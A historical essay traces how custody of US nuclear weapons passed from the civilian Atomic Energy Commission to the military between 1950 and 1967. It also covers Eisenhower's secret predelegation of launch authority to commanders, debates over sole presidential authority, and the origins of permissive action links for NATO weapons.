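By the spring of 1951, some people in the AEC also had doubts about AEC custody. In March, according to Wainstein and colleagues, the AEC's chairman told the Military Liaison Committee that the concept of AEC custody was empty because the military already did so much of the work, and that the real issue was how to divide responsibilities. The Department of Defense custody history uses nearly the same phrase, "an empty concept", but attributes the opinion only to "at least one member of the AEC".

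The difference matters a little because the chairman, Gordon Dean, acted the next month as if he had something to lose. He believed that the AEC's responsibility for nuclear material entitled him to give the president his views before any bombs went to the military. When he heard in April that the Joint Chiefs had asked for some, he called the White House and learned to his dismay that Truman had already decided to approve the request.

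## How the weapons passed to the military, 1950 to 1967

In March 1950, a year before Truman's release of bombs to the military dismayed Gordon Dean, the AEC's own staff proposed transferring the stockpile's non-nuclear components to the armed forces and also letting them do routine maintenance on the nuclear capsules. According to the Department of Defense history, the AEC did not think this would contradict Truman's 1948 decision to leave custody with civilians.

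By 1967 the AEC had no finished weapons. Wellerstein stresses that this resulted from many small decisions by Truman and his successors, not a single one. Several of these decisions created a difficulty that the next one removed.

### Casings without capsules

On 14 June 1950 Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 non-nuclear assemblies for the Mark 4 bomb, all for training. AFSWP had argued that the only way to prove its crews could assemble bombs as fast as the war plans required was to have them do it for several days on end, with bombs in stockpile condition.

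The Korean War began eleven days later, and the Joint Chiefs asked to store casings in Britain for American bombers there. The war had made transport aircraft scarce. With the casings in Britain, only the capsules would have to cross the Atlantic, and the first attacks could begin much sooner. Robert LeBaron, who now chaired the Military Liaison Committee, persuaded the AEC's commissioners to agree in July, and Truman approved the request the next day. Truman soon approved storage on Guam and an aircraft carrier as well.

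Censors removed most of the numbers from the declassified Department of Defense history. The usual figure for Britain is 89 sets by the end of July 1950. The history does list eleven aboard a carrier that left for the Mediterranean in September.

The AEC kept the capsules, so neither side had to concede the principle of custody. If the cores had been built into the bombs, Truman would have had to send usable atomic weapons to Britain or send nothing.

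On 6 April 1951 President Truman released a small number of complete bombs, usually given as nine, from a stockpile of about 438. He made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, his personal representative for their custody. The bombs reached Guam in late June.

Later that April the AEC and the Military Liaison Committee jointly proposed giving the military enough capsules to match all the casings it already had overseas. The Joint Chiefs rejected this as "untimely" without explaining why. Dean had been dismayed over the Guam bombs only weeks before his agency made this offer, so perhaps he minded being left out of the decision more than losing the weapons. The bibliography of the Department of Defense history also names him as the commissioner who had called AEC custody empty at a meeting that March. At the same meeting the AEC was surprised to hear that servicemen were already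 checking the whole stockpile, including the capsules.

### The Agreed Concepts of 1952

In December 1951 the Joint Chiefs complained that divided responsibility for the stockpile was harming the country. A special committee of the National Security Council then drew up a set of rules, "Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons", which Truman approved on 10 September 1952. Its main terms were:

- If the president decided to use atomic weapons, he would authorize the secretary of defense to use them, under whatever conditions the president specified.
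- The Department of Defense would have custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required.
- The AEC would have custody of the rest.
- The Department of Defense would guard every storage site, including the AEC's.
- The AEC would have access to weapons in military custody, so that it could see how they were holding up and modify them.

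The rules also covered production. The military would say what weapons it needed, the AEC would propose how many it could make, and the president would decide.

Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) note that the AEC strongly objected to an earlier, vaguer version of the rules on the use of weapons, and to comments from the Joint Chiefs that seemed to leave the military too much room to decide on use. The final text makes clear that possessing a weapon does not give the Department of Defense authority to use it. This was a gain for the AEC because it put in writing the distinction over which Forrestal and Truman had talked past each other in 1948.

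But the AEC lost more ground on custody. The rules set no limit on how many weapons the military could hold inside the United States, so its share would grow whenever the armed forces persuaded a president that readiness required more. A Department of Defense study that autumn predicted that the stockpile's growth would turn storage into "big business" requiring businesslike methods. The department considered asking for an executive order to transfer the entire stockpile to the military, but the secretary of defense shelved the idea after consulting the State Department and the AEC.

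### Capsules to match the casings

Truman remained cautious about sending weapons abroad. In 1952 the Joint Chiefs wanted to store components in more countries, but he replied that he did not feel justified in widening the area of risk. He said the amounts he had already authorized should be enough if the services could fly components out as quickly as they had told him. The Joint Chiefs answered that war would disrupt communications and transport, and that storing complete weapons abroad was no riskier than stationing American troops there.

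President Eisenhower found this more persuasive. On 20 June 1953 he approved the transfer of capsules to match the casings at sea and on territory where the United States could decide alone. No site could have more capsules than casings. The first capsules went to Guam and to carriers in the Atlantic and Pacific. In April 1954 the Joint Chiefs learned that they could also send complete weapons to Britain.

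According to the AEC paper that Belk sent to the White House in 1961, the capsules were transferred in 1953 because the casings "would be of no use if nuclear components were not readily available". The separation of casings from capsules, which had been the AEC's safeguard in 1950, was now an argument for handing over the capsules.

The next step was to move weapons to bases inside the United States. The government used the term "dispersal" for moving weapons from central stores to bases, ships and allied territory. Lewis Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, recommended to Eisenhower in December 1954 that the AEC keep custody of dispersed weapons. But the commission agreed with the secretary of defense that custody should pass to the military, and Eisenhower authorized the transfer. The plan would raise the military's share of nuclear components from about 19 percent that December to about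 40 percent by the following July. Five air bases would receive weapons in the first half of 1955 and eight more in the second half. Naval bases, anti-aircraft missile sites and fighter bases would follow.

### The high-yield weapons and their custodians

The AEC objected to giving up thermonuclear weapons, and in August 1955 Eisenhower partly agreed. Weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, would stay in AEC custody even on military bases.

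To carry this out, the AEC sent small detachments of civilians to bomber bases and put civilian custodians aboard ships. Under rules agreed in September, the capsules stayed in structures or compartments that the AEC controlled, or traveled with an AEC custodian. Nobody could put a live capsule into a bomb without the custodian's approval and presence. Aircrews could handle and load the other parts in an emergency without changing who had legal custody. The AEC depended mostly on military communications to reach its custodians.

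The military found the arrangement exasperating. Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's secretary of defense, told Strauss in April 1956 that it served no real purpose. Crews had to install the capsule in its insertion mechanism before they loaded the bomb. If a base had to evacuate its bombers before the AEC released the capsules, the planes would therefore leave with incomplete bombs and have to land again before they could attack. Wilson also wrote that a civilian on board a ship might reveal that it had nuclear weapons, "however well disguised by a cover plan".

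In June 1956 the AEC agreed to withdraw its civilians from ships and from the vehicles and aircraft that carried weapons. Military officers would act as the AEC's custodians instead, under the title "Designated Atomic Energy Commission Military Representative". That November Eisenhower extended the system to bases, and it was fully in force by February 1957. The representatives were the commanding officers of the bomber bases and ships.

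So the AEC still had legal custody, but the commander of the unit that would use the bomb exercised it. In peacetime he needed separate authorization from the AEC and the Department of Defense to transfer a weapon. This was some check on an honest officer, but civilian witnesses, like those at Site Baker, had been a stronger one. Wilson argued that officers would follow custody rules as faithfully as civilians. He was probably right about most officers, but Truman had worried about the few who might break the rules.

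### Automatic transfer in an emergency

A practice alert in June 1955 had exposed serious delays in releasing the weapons that the AEC still held. The Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956) contains the remedy, which Eisenhower had approved that April. From 1 July, all finished weapons in AEC custody would pass to the military automatically in a "defense emergency". Any of the following would count as one:

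- a major attack by a communist power on American forces overseas, or on allied forces anywhere, if a senior American commander confirmed it;
- an overt attack of any kind on the United States, confirmed in the same way;
- an air defense alert, including a yellow or red warning, from the head of the Continental Air Defense Command.

Seven other commanders could declare an emergency, among them the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe. Their message would include a code word. The local commander would give the AEC's custodian a signed certificate with the code word on it, and the custodian had to release everything at once. He did not need a code word for an air defense alert. The president would receive a report that the transfer had begun, and the weapons would go back to the AEC when the emergency was over.

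In 1948 Truman had said that the military would get the bombs only on his specific order. Under the agreement, a general could get all of them because of a radar warning, and the president would hear about it afterwards. The agreement did not authorize anyone to use the weapons, but Eisenhower was separately giving commanders advance permission to use them in some circumstances. According to the AEC paper in Belk's memorandum, automatic transfer made it more urgent to settle a national policy on use, and the AEC's concerted effort to defend civilian control ended that spring.

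The two agencies tightened the procedure in 1960. Transfer was no longer automatic, and after a declaration of emergency only the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority could order it. The change mattered less by then because the AEC had few weapons left to transfer.

### The last weapons

In 1958 Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, asked the AEC to give up the high-yield weapons. The AEC agreed, and on 26 February 1959 Eisenhower directed the transfer of all dispersed weapons, whatever their yield. The military now had about 82 percent of the stockpile. The AEC kept only a reserve for the Joint Chiefs at central storage sites.

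On 16 January 1961, four days before he left office, Eisenhower approved another large transfer, and the AEC objected once more. In February its acting chairman told President Kennedy that the agency now had only about 10 percent of the weapons and would not act on the order until Kennedy had reviewed it. The AEC said it could not separate its worry about overstocking in Europe from its concern over the loss of civilian control. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, protested against the delay. The AEC then sent the White House its history of the custody question, but this did little to help its case. Belk wrote in his covering note that the AEC apparently wanted to keep custody and had "chosen this rather poor way of saying it".

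The military's share kept growing, and by fiscal 1966 the AEC had 1,800 weapons, about 6 percent of the total. In July 1966 AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg proposed transferring those too. The AEC was storing them at eight Department of Defense sites, and a transfer would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. The two agencies spent the winter arguing over how to describe the AEC's remaining responsibilities. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, and the agencies signed a new stockpile agreement in March. The AEC continued to check the quality of weapons, modify them and retire them, but it no longer had custody of any finished ones.

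| Date | Armed forces | AEC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1950 | None, except briefly for training | All | Department of Defense |
| January 1953 | A few dozen of about 1,000 bombs | The rest | Wellerstein |
| December 1954 | About 19% of nuclear components (authorized) | About 81% | Department of Defense |
| July 1955 | About 40% of nuclear components (planned) | About 60% | Department of Defense |
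| 1959 | About 82% | About 18% | Department of Defense |
| February 1961 | About 90% | About 10% | Department of Defense |
| Fiscal 1966 | About 94% | About 6% | Department of Defense |
| March 1967 | All finished weapons | None | Department of Defense |

The Department of Defense history explains the final transfer partly by speed. Leaders now had minutes instead of hours to decide, and civilian custody of warheads on missiles in silos and submarines would have seriously weakened the country's defenses. This explains well why the military already had those warheads, but the weapons transferred in 1967 were a reserve in storage. The AEC gave them up because keeping them seemed pointless. Civilian custody of the reserve cost about $160 per weapon per year.

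### Why the AEC lost the weapons

Wellerstein gives three connected causes for the transfer: a growing Soviet threat, an AEC that fought less hard than it had under Lilienthal, and bomb designs that made separate custody harder.

The threat of war best explains why the weapons passed to the military. In 1949 Truman told the AEC's advisers that his refusal to give the military custody would stand, but he began sending bomb parts overseas within weeks of the outbreak of war in Korea. In 1955 the Joint Chiefs argued that commanders needed the weapons on hand because they planned to use most of them in the first few days of a war. They also argued that scattered weapons would be harder for an enemy to destroy.

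However, a weapon can move to a base without changing custodian, as the high-yield weapons did in 1955. That arrangement was clumsy, and it would have become much clumsier as the stockpile grew from about 440 weapons in 1951 to about 12,300 in 1959. Wellerstein does not list this growth as a separate cause, but it probably belongs on the list.

The AEC's own attitude also mattered. When it objected in 1952 and 1955, it got clearer wording on use and kept the largest weapons for a while. It agreed to the transfers of 1954 and 1959, and it proposed the one in 1967. Wellerstein suggests that later commissioners either thought the dispute had become less relevant or trusted the military more. The AEC might have kept more weapons for longer if it had resisted consistently, though the failed protest of 1961 suggests that by then it was too late.

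Removable capsules had let presidents settle the custody dispute in stages. They could release the casings first and some of the capsules later, and the AEC's custodians could lock up the remaining capsules while aircrews worked on everything else. Sealed-pit weapons ended this arrangement because their cores were built in. Wellerstein thinks designers could have kept the parts separable, and argues that the designs changed as they did partly because custody was already shifting to the military.

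The Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile is evidence for his view. A custodian could remove and keep its warhead's arming plug, so two organizations could still share control of a weapon after weapons no longer had a separate capsule. This would not have worked everywhere, because on some missiles, such as the Thor and Jupiter, removing a vital part would have slowed the launch too much. But the government could often have a separate custodian if it wanted one badly enough, and at some Nike Hercules sites it used one to keep the warheads from American soldiers.

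### Custody inside the military

In 1961 the Army began assigning Nike Hercules missiles to the National Guard, whose members served their states unless the federal government called them up. By January 1969 there were 44 Guard batteries in the continental United States and six more in Hawaii. They took operational orders from active Army commanders and did the same work as active Army batteries. But because guardsmen did not work for the Department of Defense, about six active-duty soldiers at each site had custody of the warheads.

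This was much like the AEC's arrangement at air bases in 1955. The unit that would fire the weapon lived beside it and trained to use it, while a few people who answered to someone else controlled access to it. The guardsmen were treated differently because of who employed them, and nobody seems to have thought them less competent or less loyal than other soldiers.

A law that took effect on 1 January 1969 made the Guard's full-time technicians federal employees, and the Joint Chiefs soon asked to give them custody. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, asked how much this would save and whether the technicians might unionize. The Joint Chiefs replied that federal employees could not legally strike. President Nixon approved the change in February 1970, which freed about 280 soldiers and saved about $2.3 million a year. The Air National Guard had to wait until October 1972 because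 the secretary of defense had at first thought the savings too small to raise with the president.

The new rules for the Army Guard required enough protection that anyone trying to reach a warhead without permission would have to use force against a federal employee. Each state's governor, or someone acting for him, had to agree in writing that in their custodial work the technicians answered only to a federal chain of command. Although the technicians now held the warheads, only an active-duty officer in that chain could release one for use.

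## Who may order nuclear use: the president and predelegation

By 1961 the armed forces held nearly all the weapons, but the right to decide on their use belonged to the president. No president had clearly claimed that right before the United States dropped the first two bombs.

Truman never signed an order to bomb Hiroshima or Nagasaki. According to The President and the Bomb, General Groves wrote the strike order of 25 July 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it, and Truman informally agreed to plans already under way. Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference". On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves told General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, that another bomb could be dropped on Japan in about a week. Marshall answered the same day that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that he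 had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

This order applied only to Japan, and no general rule followed for three years. In early 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning the force that became the Strategic Air Command, wrote that someone at a very high level, "probably" the president, would choose the times and targets of atomic attacks. When Kenneth Royall asked the National Security Council for a policy in May 1948, he thought the Joint Chiefs might be entitled to use the bomb on their own initiative. The State Department noted that the question had never officially come before it.

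The council answered in September with NSC-30, which left the decision to use atomic weapons in a war to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required". It did not settle whether the United States would use them. Until then, civilian custody had largely served in place of a formal rule on who could order their use.

NSC-30 was a policy paper, and Congress had passed no law on who could order a nuclear attack. In November 1950, after Truman's remarks at a press conference raised fears that he might use the bomb in Korea, the White House issued a clarification that wrongly stated that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb". It was probably stretching the 1946 Act's clause on transferring bombs to cover their use. Most modern defenders of the president's authority instead cite his constitutional role as commander in chief, but they adopted that argument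 later.

The mistake matters because a president can relax a rule that rests on presidential policy without asking Congress. Eisenhower did this in secret.

### What Eisenhower authorized in advance

A Soviet attack might kill the president or cut his communications before he could order a reply. Eisenhower therefore gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation, which he introduced in stages. In April 1956 he authorized their use against aircraft attacking the United States. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reports that American war plans called for thousands of nuclear air defense weapons. A commander would have had little time to fire them once bombers were approaching.

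On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower signed a much broader authorization. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, summarized it the next year in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. Besides air defense, the authorization covered defense of the United States against attack by sea, defense of American forces abroad and in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It could not take effect until the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them, and Eisenhower approved them.

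This took about two years, partly because the weapons might explode on allied soil. In June 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the instructions would leak and that allies might restrict the use of American nuclear weapons or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He also agreed that commanders must respect agreements with their host countries. Lay noticed that one change weakened the wording by replacing a requirement for the host country's consent with a reference to any agreements that applied.

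Burr (2001) published the resulting instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. The government had revised them several times between January 1959 and May 1960. They applied to a few "Authorizing Commanders", including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. According to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, there were at most seven such commanders, all three- or four-star generals or admirals.

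The declassified papers show several limits on what they could do:

- The enemy had to have made a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or to major American forces. Minor clashes did not count.
- There had to be too little time to get a decision from the president or whoever was acting for him.
- The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president again.
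- For retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States, communication between the president and the Defense Department had to be impossible, and someone had to confirm through approved procedures that the attack had happened.

*Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, from February 1957, also required commanders to use no more weapons than necessary and to report to the president at once.

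Eisenhower worked on the wording himself. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. But the instructions left a lot to a commander's judgment. They allowed a nuclear response to an attack on American forces overseas even if the attack was not nuclear. Burr points out that if the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

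Lay found other problems in the 1958 draft. As an example of an attack, it gave a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port underwater. It also allowed commanders to assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead.

Perhaps the most alarming passage is in the orders to the head of the Atlantic Command, which the State Department published in *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only if he had tried every available means of communication and they had all failed. Silence could apparently count as evidence of an attack, but censors removed much of the surrounding text, which may have required other evidence as well.

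### The case for predelegation, and the case against

Feaver and Geers add a third requirement to the always/never dilemma, that civilians should control nuclear weapons more strictly than any others. They think predelegation has advantages over the alternatives. One alternative is to rely on the line of succession, which runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. A nuclear attack on Washington could kill most of these people, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Another is to pass command to the next most senior officer, but this might be unconstitutional, and several people could believe they were in charge as communications failed and came back. Under predelegation, the president has already given the order, with whatever conditions he likes. It also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive any attack would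 be extremely expensive.

Predelegation depends on the commander's honesty. If he is to act when he cannot get orders from Washington, he must already have everything he needs to issue a valid order, and his subordinates could not tell whether he was entitled to issue it. A coded lock doesn't solve this problem, because he would need the code in advance, and the lock does not restrain someone who has the code.

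This worry was reasonable. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The published parts of Eisenhower's authorization were about responding to attacks, and nothing in them would have allowed that. LeMay may have been boasting, but a general with thousands of weapons and a willingness to exceed his orders would have been far more dangerous than the lieutenant colonel Truman had worried about.

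The secrecy also weakened deterrence, because an enemy who doesn't know that commanders can retaliate on their own has no reason to be deterred by it. It also kept Congress and the public from judging the risk. According to Feaver and Geers, the government should publish presidential delegations of authority in the Federal Register, its official journal, but it never did so for nuclear weapons.

### One attack, in 1949 and in 1960

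Suppose that Soviet forces attack American troops in West Germany, and the American commander there cannot reach Washington.

| | 1949 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weapons? | The AEC, in the United States | The armed forces, including units in Europe |
| Who may order their use? | The president or his successor | The president or his successor; if neither is reachable in time, the American commander in chief in Europe |
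| On what authority? | NSC-30, plus the president's power under the 1946 Act to transfer bombs to the military | Eisenhower's authorization of May 1957 and the instructions issued under it |
| Against what? | Whatever the president chooses | The attacking forces |

In 1949, the U.S. commander in Germany had no nuclear weapons and no authority to use one. If Washington had lost contact with Germany, Truman could still have ordered an attack, but his order would have had to reach the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and military crews would then have had to assemble the bombs and fly them overseas. If nobody with presidential authority could be found, nobody would have been allowed to use a bomb.

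In 1960 the commander in chief in Europe had both nuclear weapons and conditional permission to use them. According to a National Security Archive account, he had to make every effort to consult the president "consistent with the preservation of his command". If he could not get through, or had to act at once to prevent a catastrophic defeat, he could use nuclear weapons against the forces attacking him. The general whose troops were under fire did not necessarily have the same permission. Eisenhower's 1957 authorization allowed it to extend down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but in December 1958 he worried about it reaching the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval.

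According to the Archive, the commander in chief could not automatically strike the Soviet Union itself unless the United States was also under attack. The less restrictive 1958 draft allowed strikes on all parts of the attacking forces, including those inside Soviet bloc territory, and Lay warned that with long-range weapons this might amount to retaliation. The orders to the European commander might show how Eisenhower resolved the point, but the State Department's published version, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, is missing four pages.

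Legally, the authority to order nuclear use came from the president in both years, but in 1960 a general could have started a nuclear war without any civilian taking part in the decision that day.

### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy became president, Eisenhower and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the contents of the emergency satchel later called the football. The satchel held a book of the advance authorizations, according to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020). Kennedy left the authorizations in force.

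President Johnson approved an updated version of the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance, on 26 March 1964. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, describes an aide's notes from a briefing Johnson had received three weeks earlier. According to the notes, the vice president would be in charge if commanders could not reach the president, and the secretary of defense would be in charge if there was no vice president. The country had no vice president in March 1964, but the Speaker of the House was next in line by law, so even people at the White House seem not to have been following the legal order of succession.

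That September, Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent in the presidential election, talked publicly about predelegation. Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told him privately that this was inaccurate and that he could be accused of deception. Bundy recommended admitting that instructions existed for some very special situations, but Johnson did not correct the record.

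Bundy then summarized the instructions for him in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Commanders could respond to an air or space attack on the United States, or an imminent missile attack from the sea, without contacting the president if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack. In those two situations, they could hit only military targets in the air or at sea. If there was a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on American forces abroad or at sea, they had to make every effort to reach the president before acting. Bundy traced the distinction to Eisenhower's belief that the decision to use a nuclear weapon was much less serious when it would hit only military forces.

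Bundy understated the plan when he wrote that commanders would retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States with a strategic attack on the Soviet Union. In March Goodpaster had explained that the instructions covered all the Soviet and Chinese allies except Yugoslavia, according to a document published by the National Security Archive (2018). China would have been a target even if it had done nothing. The main war plan allowed a president to spare China, so commanders following his instructions after his death would have had less choice than he did.

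Johnson changed these instructions in October 1968. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Clark Clifford, by then secretary of defense, recommended directing the response at either the Soviet Union or China, not both, and allowing a limited response if the attack was small or accidental. He also wanted commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the new instructions the next day.

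Under Clifford's change, a commander in Germany who was cut off from Washington during a conventional invasion would still have held nuclear weapons, but would no longer have had advance permission to use them.

Little is public about what happened next. Feaver and Geers cite a report that in 1976 the government planned to revoke some or all of the predelegated authority. In 1998 a Clinton administration official refused to comment, but other sources told the Los Angeles Times that some of the authority still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). When Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017, the public did not know whether any of it remained. The government had also withheld large parts of the 1964 and 1968 instructions and some of Eisenhower's. Burr reported in 2001 that the Defense Department had apparently objected to releasing Eisenhower's full text because some of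 it related to war plans still in effect. The public therefore has a fairly clear picture of the general rules of the 1960s but does not know the exact conditions for using them.

### One civilian, with no veto

Truman's system of presidential control was still in place when Burr wrote in 2020. The president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. The President and the Bomb explains that the secretary of defense does not have to consent, although many people believe he does. Under the rules Truman approved in 1952, the secretary received his authority from the president and had no separate right to refuse. An officer might disobey an order he considered illegal, but that is not a formal veto.

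The president's sole authority to order nuclear use is a strict form of civilian control, and it concentrates great power in one person. Truman kept the decision away from the military by reserving it for himself. Whether a civilian or a soldier decides is a separate question from how many people must agree. AEC custody had put the bombs in civilian hands and also involved a second institution in their release, though one that had to obey the president. When the AEC lost custody, it lost its part in releasing the weapons, but an elected civilian still had authority over their use. Predelegation spread that authority to more people, all of them military officers.

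The main reform proposals would make the president share the decision. Feaver described three of them to the Senate in 2017. One would clarify the chain of command, so that officers lower down could be sure someone had properly vetted an order. Another would require additional cabinet officials to certify an order in some circumstances. The third would make certain uses illegal unless the president first consulted Congress.

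The United States once accepted a foreign government's formal veto over its use of nuclear weapons. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither the United States nor Britain could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. A new arrangement in January 1948 ended that requirement. By 1950, Truman said only that he wanted to keep the British prime minister informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use.

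Feaver warned that all three proposals raised constitutional questions because they might take away powers that belong to the president. He added that reforms could face the always/never dilemma, or work-arounds could undo them. He preferred measures that would give the president and his advisers more time, such as better communications and missile defenses. He urged Congress to be very careful about writing any particular fix into law.

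Relying on cabinet officials is also a problem because the president chooses them and can dismiss them. A president determined to attack might replace an official who refused, though this would take time and alert other people. Members of Congress are more independent but would be harder to reach quickly and in secret.

The objection about speed is strongest when missiles are already on their way, and much weaker when the president is considering first use and has days to decide. A consent rule limited to first use would therefore avoid much of the always/never problem. But the United States has relied on the threat of first use to deter conventional attacks on its allies, and an enemy might take that threat less seriously if a second person could block the launch.

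## Permissive action links: control by code

The president's rules on ordering nuclear use applied to American officers. But by 1960 some American bombs and warheads were on aircraft and missiles that belonged to NATO allies, and foreign pilots and crews would have delivered them in a war. A few American guards stood between those crews and a weapon that was ready to use. The government responded with a coded lock, called a permissive action link (PAL).

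### American weapons on allied aircraft

In December 1957 Secretary of State Dulles offered NATO a stockpile of nuclear warheads in Europe "under U.S. custody". According to the Department of Defense history, the allies would provide storage sites and protect them from outside attack, while American detachments kept the warheads. If war came, the detachments would release them to allied units on the orders of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general. NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control over access that taking a weapon without authorization would require force, but did not specify how much.

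With slower weapons, such as the short-range Honest John missile, the American custodian kept the nuclear capsule or the arming plug and inserted it only after he had authority to fire. But General Lauris Norstad, the supreme commander, wanted some units ready within fifteen minutes. In January 1960 he decided to put allied strike forces on Quick Reaction Alert, with complete weapons aboard their planes and missiles.

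The Thor and Jupiter missiles, which had longer ranges, also stood ready with their warheads attached. To launch one, the crew had to turn two keys in the control panel, one held by an American custodian and the other by an officer of the host country. The Department of Defense history says that American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

American law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, and in 1958 the Defense Department had assured Congress that the nuclear components would stay separate from the planes and missiles. By 1960 officials disagreed about whether a bomb on an allied plane was still in American possession. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought loading the bomb created joint possession, and he proposed changing the law to allow joint possession with Congress's approval. Representative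 Chet Holifield, a senior member of the committee, thought a soldier beside a parked plane was almost as good as one guarding a storage bunker, but that American possession ended once the plane took off. The State and Defense Departments maintained that the arrangement was legal, and that the president could let the planes take off with their bombs if an attack was imminent.

Holifield's position seems closest to the physical facts. The guard could at least shoot while the plane was on the runway, but the United States had no way to disable the bomb after takeoff.

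### What the Joint Committee found

In late 1960 Holifield and four other members of the Joint Committee visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The AEC's acting chairman and advisers from the weapons laboratories went with them. In a letter to President Kennedy on 15 February 1961, published as Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), Holifield called the custody system "fictional" and drew particular attention to the Jupiter bases in Italy and Turkey.

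In the best-known story from the trip, an armed alert plane stood on a runway in Germany with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. An 18-year-old American with a carbine was guarding the plane. The visitors asked what he would do if the pilot started to take off, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead. Details of the story vary between tellings, but the arrangement it describes matches what the committee reported.

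Holifield later explained his worries to General Lemnitzer of the Joint Chiefs in a closed session in September 1962. In the transcript published by the National Security Archive, he calls American custody a "token". He feared that an ally's government might be unstable or infiltrated by communists, and he mentioned a possible "Colonel's Revolt" in which rebels seized the weapons. At one base, the committee had found Americans relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad's headquarters in Paris, so a custodian who doubted an order might have had trouble checking it.

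The committee's report accused the Defense Department of breaking the law by keeping Congress uninformed. It doubted that the alert procedures were legal, and recommended that the government ask Congress to change the law if it wanted to keep those procedures. It also recommended PALs on all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, better communications, and protection against rifle fire.

Agnew had suggested the lock, an electronic device with a master control in American hands. The AEC's laboratories began developing one soon after the trip. They planned to put a coded switch inside the warhead, where an intruder could not easily reach it.

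The report reached Kennedy while he was reviewing how NATO would use nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense history suggests that the report may have been the "decisive blow" against the military, which had won custody of the weapons but would soon lose some of its control over them.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

In April 1961, Kennedy issued a directive that the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* records as "Improving the Security of Nuclear Weapons in NATO Europe Against Unauthorized Use". A year later he approved sending more weapons to Europe for allied forces and, in the same order, told the AEC and the Defense Department to make every effort to develop and install PALs. He then asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what locks were available and how soon they could be in place.

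Wiesner's reply of 29 May 1962, included in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), distinguishes four things a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping one mentally ill person from using a weapon;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat;
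- making weapons useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized them by force.

Existing precautions already partly addressed the first, and Wiesner thought the new equipment would probably be decisive there. He also thought it would deter unauthorized use by troops. His review did not cover the legal question. Full protection against seizure would need more research, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

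For aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles, the AEC recommended an electromechanical lock that worked with a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so for the time being a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for their arming plugs. The plugs for these bombs, and for artillery shells and short-range missiles, would go into safes that could destroy their contents. The AEC had nothing for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon that was too small for the equipment and might be very near the front line.

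Wiesner gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiters and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would take until June 1963. The broadest covered every weapon sent to Europe for NATO, including weapons for American units, those in Britain and those for aircraft on carriers in European waters, and would take until August 1964. On 6 June Kennedy chose the broadest in National Security Action Memorandum 160. He also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks.

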